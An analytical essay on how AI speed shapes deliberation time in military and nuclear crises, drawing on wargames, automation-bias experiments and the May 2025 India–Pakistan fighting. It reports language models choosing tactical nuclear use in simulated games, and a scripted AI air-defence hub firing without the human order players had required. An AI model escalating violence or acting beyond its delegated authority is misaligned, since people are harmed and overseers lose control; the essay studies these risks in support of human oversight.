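Horowitz thinks both camps could be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about as much as it deserves. Too little trust is also dangerous in a crisis, because officers may ignore software that correctly identifies an alarm as false. He expects countries that are confident they could retaliate after an attack to take fewer risks with AI. By that logic, the most vulnerable nuclear powers are the most tempted to automate, and he names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan.

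### Minutes saved and minutes lost

The two cases differ mainly in what they assume about the opponent. Suppose leaders have 30 minutes' warning, their staff need 12 minutes to process the data, and their forces need 8 to act. That leaves 10 minutes to deliberate. The table shows what happens if software cuts processing to 2 minutes, and if the opponent's software cuts the warning to 15 minutes.

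| Who has faster software | Warning | Processing | Action | Left for deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 30 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Only one's own side | 30 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Both sides | 15 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Only the opponent | 15 | 12 | 8 | −5 |

In the last row, leaders would have to act five minutes before their staff had finished with the data, either on an incomplete picture or on a decision made in advance.

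Faster software gives a side 10 more minutes whatever its opponent does, so each side has a good reason to buy it. But if both buy it, each has 5 minutes instead of the original 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether fast software helps leaders depends on how much their opponent's software shortens the warning, which nobody has measured. In this example, leaders with fast software are better off than before as long as the warning stays above 20 minutes. Software can't shorten a missile's flight, but it can shorten preparations that the other side might notice, such as hours of radio traffic between headquarters. Ships still have to sail and aircraft still have to refuel, so a surprise attack by a large force may give almost as much warning as it used to, while an attack by forces already in position may give much less.

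### What players did in wargames

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND held a wargame in which both people and autonomous systems made decisions. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This is an odd signal, because an opponent can't see a software setting the way it can see a carrier leave port, and can't check that the setting hasn't been changed back.

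The game was exploratory. A single wargame can reveal a route to war that planners have overlooked, but not how often crises would follow that route. Showing that speed was the cause would require having similar players face the same crisis with slower systems.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) came closer to an experiment. The researchers put 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence and academia into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group. The researchers randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon and its crew's level of training. In the second half of the game, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, whatever the team had recommended. China then either escalated or tried to preserve the status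 quo.

Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on what the teams chose, but China's behaviour did. Of the teams that had taken aggressive actions in the first half, 94 percent did so again, compared with 65 percent of those that had taken de-escalatory ones. The results suggest that people respond more to what an opponent seems to want than to the technical details of a weapon. However, each comparison of accuracy involved only about 24 teams on each side, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also didn't vary how long the teams had to decide.

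Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a related game in which Keating played one of China's military leaders. The scenario included an AI hub that could coordinate a whole fleet's air defences and had been 95 percent accurate in tests. Every group required a person to give the final order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. As in Lamparth's game, the organisers had scripted an accident. The hub malfunctioned and killed American soldiers despite the groups' precautions, so the game shows how people react to an accident, not how likely one is. The players' caution is some evidence against the fear that pressure will quickly make people hand over control, but they were in a conference room in Washington and faced no real attack.

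Games played by language models are evidence about the models. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. But in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), the AI players at first avoided war. Results also depend on the model and its instructions, though changing the instructions can have surprisingly little effect. Lamparth and colleagues described all the members of a simulated team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths", and it made no significant difference to what the team did. A headquarters that wants advice from a model would have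 to test that model with the instructions it plans to use.

### Taking a machine's advice in seconds

Deliberation time helps only if people use it to question what the software tells them. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people question such advice in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

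Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After AI advice, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent and those with the most 16 percent. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people most deferential to it, which matters for a system like Maven that gained tens of thousands of new users within a year. Participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them both less time and a more obscured picture, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

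Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, according to the paper's statistical model.

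The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful. The paper says it counts only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But its totals of 1,592 and 516 rounds are close to the roughly 1,560 and 524 that the design should have produced for all easier rounds with AI advice. If the totals include rounds in which the AI and the person agreed, a person who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

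The cadets' better result is encouraging, but training may not be the reason. During practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways, and the civilians took part three years earlier.

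The cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing" as when told that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a label. Real officers would also have to rely on such labels, and the public evidence behind Maven's label is thin.

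Other recent studies have looked more directly at time pressure, mostly in medicine:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people assessed medical images with AI advice. A measure of how far they moved towards the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had less time. More experienced participants relied on it less.
- *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, reviews earlier experiments and suggests that people in a hurry stick to whichever judgement comes first. If the AI speaks first, they tend to keep its answer. If they have already decided, they are less likely to change their minds.
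- *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies, published between 1993 and 2025, as evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools.

The effect therefore seems real but moderate, at least in the pathology experiment. A simple precaution would be to have officers record their own judgement before they see the software's. This takes longer, and a hurried officer may then cling to a bad first guess, but it would give others an independent opinion to compare with the software's.

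High stakes may not make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer when more depended on the answer, but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice became less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more likely to override bad advice, but didn't restore their willingness to admit that they didn't know. This reluctance may matter even more in a crisis than the tendency to follow wrong advice, because a president's advisers sometimes need to answer "we don't know yet" to justify waiting.

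These experiments show what individuals tend to choose when they are alone at a screen. None of them reproduces a military headquarters, where people argue with one another and may have trained together for years.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

According to Keating, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was probably the first between two nuclear-armed rivals in which both used AI-augmented weapons. In *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), the London research group BASIC judges it to be their most serious military confrontation since 1971. The table combines BASIC's account with those in NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* and ORF America's *2025 India-Pakistan crisis*.

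| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan. |
| 7 May | India fired missiles at nine sites that it said terrorists used. Pakistan shot down four Indian jets, by NBR's count, and sent drones against bases in 15 places that night. |
| 8 May | India attacked Pakistani radars with drones. Pakistan launched missiles and drones at 36 places. |
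| 9 and 10 May | Each side attacked the other's air defences and bases. |
| 10 May | A ceasefire began in the afternoon. |

Both countries fought with networked sensors. India's air force runs the Integrated Air Command and Control System, which merges data from military and civilian radars. It is linked to the army's newer Akashteer network, which directs anti-aircraft guns and short-range missiles. Indian officials credited these networks with stopping most of the incoming drones and missiles. Pakistani officials told Reuters that a data link built in Pakistan had passed the radar picture from a Swedish-made surveillance aircraft to Chinese-made J-10 fighters. The fighters could then approach with their own radars off, which made them harder to detect.

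Fusion was only part of Pakistan's success in the air. Indian officials told Reuters that their pilots had believed they were out of range because Indian intelligence had underestimated the reach of the Chinese missiles. Knowing every aircraft's exact position would not have corrected that mistake.

Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) found that Pakistan's air defences intercepted or interfered with some Indian strikes but left the country seriously vulnerable. QOSHE's summary of his findings, *India Performed Creditably In May 2025 India-Pakistan War, Says Stimson Centre Analyst* (2026), says India defended itself well against similar attacks. This gives some support to India's claims about its networks, although the result also depended on the number and quality of the weapons each side fired.

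India later made larger claims for AI. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the fighting, said the army had used 23 software applications. Some helped identify Pakistani transmitters and combine sensor reports into one picture, and he cited 94 percent accuracy. As with Maven, it isn't clear what this percentage measures. He didn't compare how long decisions took with and without the software.

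The most dangerous moment may have come early on 10 May, when India struck Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. The base is just over a mile from the military body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said his government had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the approaching missile carried a nuclear warhead.

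No software could have made 45 seconds long enough for deliberation. Sensors could have measured the missile's speed and course, but these don't reveal what kind of warhead it carries. Pakistan waited, the missile turned out to be conventional, and Pakistan responded with conventional weapons within hours. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the attack had "left us with no option but to retaliate".

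Diplomats had meanwhile been calling both governments. The Stimson Center credits mainly the United States with the diplomacy that preceded the ceasefire, and *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) also describes outside urging. India, which still calls the result only an "understanding", insists that the two armies settled the matter directly. Its government says the Pakistani general in charge of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Both accounts could be true, since foreign pressure may have led to the call.

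### Did AI, missiles or politics set the pace?

India responded more slowly in 2025 than in earlier crises, which suggests that AI didn't set the pace. It attacked 15 days after the killings at Pahalgam, compared with 11 days after the attack on its army base at Uri in 2016 and 12 days after the Pulwama bombing in 2019. Governments spent those days choosing targets, preparing forces and building support abroad. Software may have helped with the targets, but it evidently didn't determine when the leaders were ready.

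Missiles and drones did more to shape the four days of fighting. They let each side strike deep inside the other's territory without sending troops or pilots across the border, which probably made it politically easier to strike again. They also explain the 45 seconds at Nur Khan. AI may have mattered most in air defence, where crews had to sort out many drones at once. If AI helped crews stop more drones, it may have slowed escalation, because a drone that kills nobody creates less pressure for revenge.

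But the networks also gave each side a reason to attack the other's radars, because they made air defence stronger. India attacked Pakistan's radars on the second day. A country that loses its radars has less warning of the next missile and less evidence of where it is heading. In the earlier example, that would be like cutting the warning time from 30 minutes to 15 without any improvement in the attacker's software.

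Keating writes that misinformation, some of it AI-generated, flooded social media in both countries and pushed them towards more aggressive positions. Even if a commander could see from fused radar data that a reported attack on a city had not happened, millions of people who believed the report could still demand revenge.

Political decisions seem to have determined when the fighting started and stopped. BASIC argues that past crises between India and Pakistan ended partly because each trusted the other not to force it into a humiliating defeat or a nuclear war. A fast information system doesn't create that trust, and accounts of the 2025 crisis could weaken it. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines how the differences between the two countries' accounts may shape the next crisis. If each concludes that it won because of its technology, both may be willing to escalate further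 next time.

### Pauses, hotlines and limits on delegation

A deliberate pause is the most direct remedy for a lack of time. During the flash crash of 2010, an automatic safeguard halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and its price stabilised soon afterwards. Markets can do this because one exchange controls the trading, but in a war each side would have to stop on its own while fearing that the other might not.

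Whether a pause is worth the risk depends on what delay would cost. Suppose one in five warnings of an attack is false, and ten more minutes of checking would expose 80 percent of the false ones. A needless strike costs 100, in whatever units leaders use to compare disasters, and waiting during a real attack costs C:

- expected benefit of waiting: 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16
- expected cost of waiting: 0.8 × C

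Waiting is better as long as C is below 20. Governments can lower C long before a crisis by dispersing aircraft, strengthening shelters and keeping spare command posts. These measures don't involve AI, but they may give leaders more time to deliberate than faster software would, because they reduce the damage from being slow. They also don't reduce the opponent's warning time.

Pauses suit some decisions much better than others. A government deciding whether to bomb an air base in retaliation can usually wait ten minutes, since the base will still be there the next day, but a ship's crew can't wait that long before shooting at an approaching missile.

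Hotlines cost little money, and the one between India and Pakistan worked on 10 May. It helped that the two generals already had a direct line and the authority to agree on a time. But a hotline is useful only if one side calls and the other answers. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, India took two days to admit the mistake publicly, and Pakistan complained that nobody had used the hotline to warn it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

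Faster systems make an early call between governments more important. If two air-defence networks can exchange fire within a minute of an accident, the call has to come before either side next decides to retaliate, so governments can't spend a day in meetings first. Governments could agree in advance that certain events, such as a missile crossing the border by mistake, require a call within ten minutes, even if the caller doesn't yet know the cause.

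Rules about targets could prevent some misunderstandings. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. The agreement covers sites such as reactors and enrichment plants, but not military headquarters. Extending it to nuclear command posts and a zone around each would have prohibited the strike on Nur Khan. Pakistan might then shelter conventional forces inside the zones, so India would want the zones to be small. Both countries would also find it awkward to tell an enemy where their command posts are.

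Many countries support limits on delegation in principle. About 60 have endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI that asks them to train users to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, under which countries would share information about how they deploy such systems. That information could help a captain tell a malfunction from an attack, although no navy would want to reveal exactly how its drones respond to threats.

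A limit also has to hold when the software fails. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, told Keating that meaningful control requires, at a minimum, that a system never exceed the authority people have given it. In the Hoover game, the players had required a human order and the hub fired without one. A physical switch that the software can't operate would be a better safeguard than a setting in a menu. The switch would not protect against a person who has the key but has misread the situation, as Captain Rogers had on the Vincennes.
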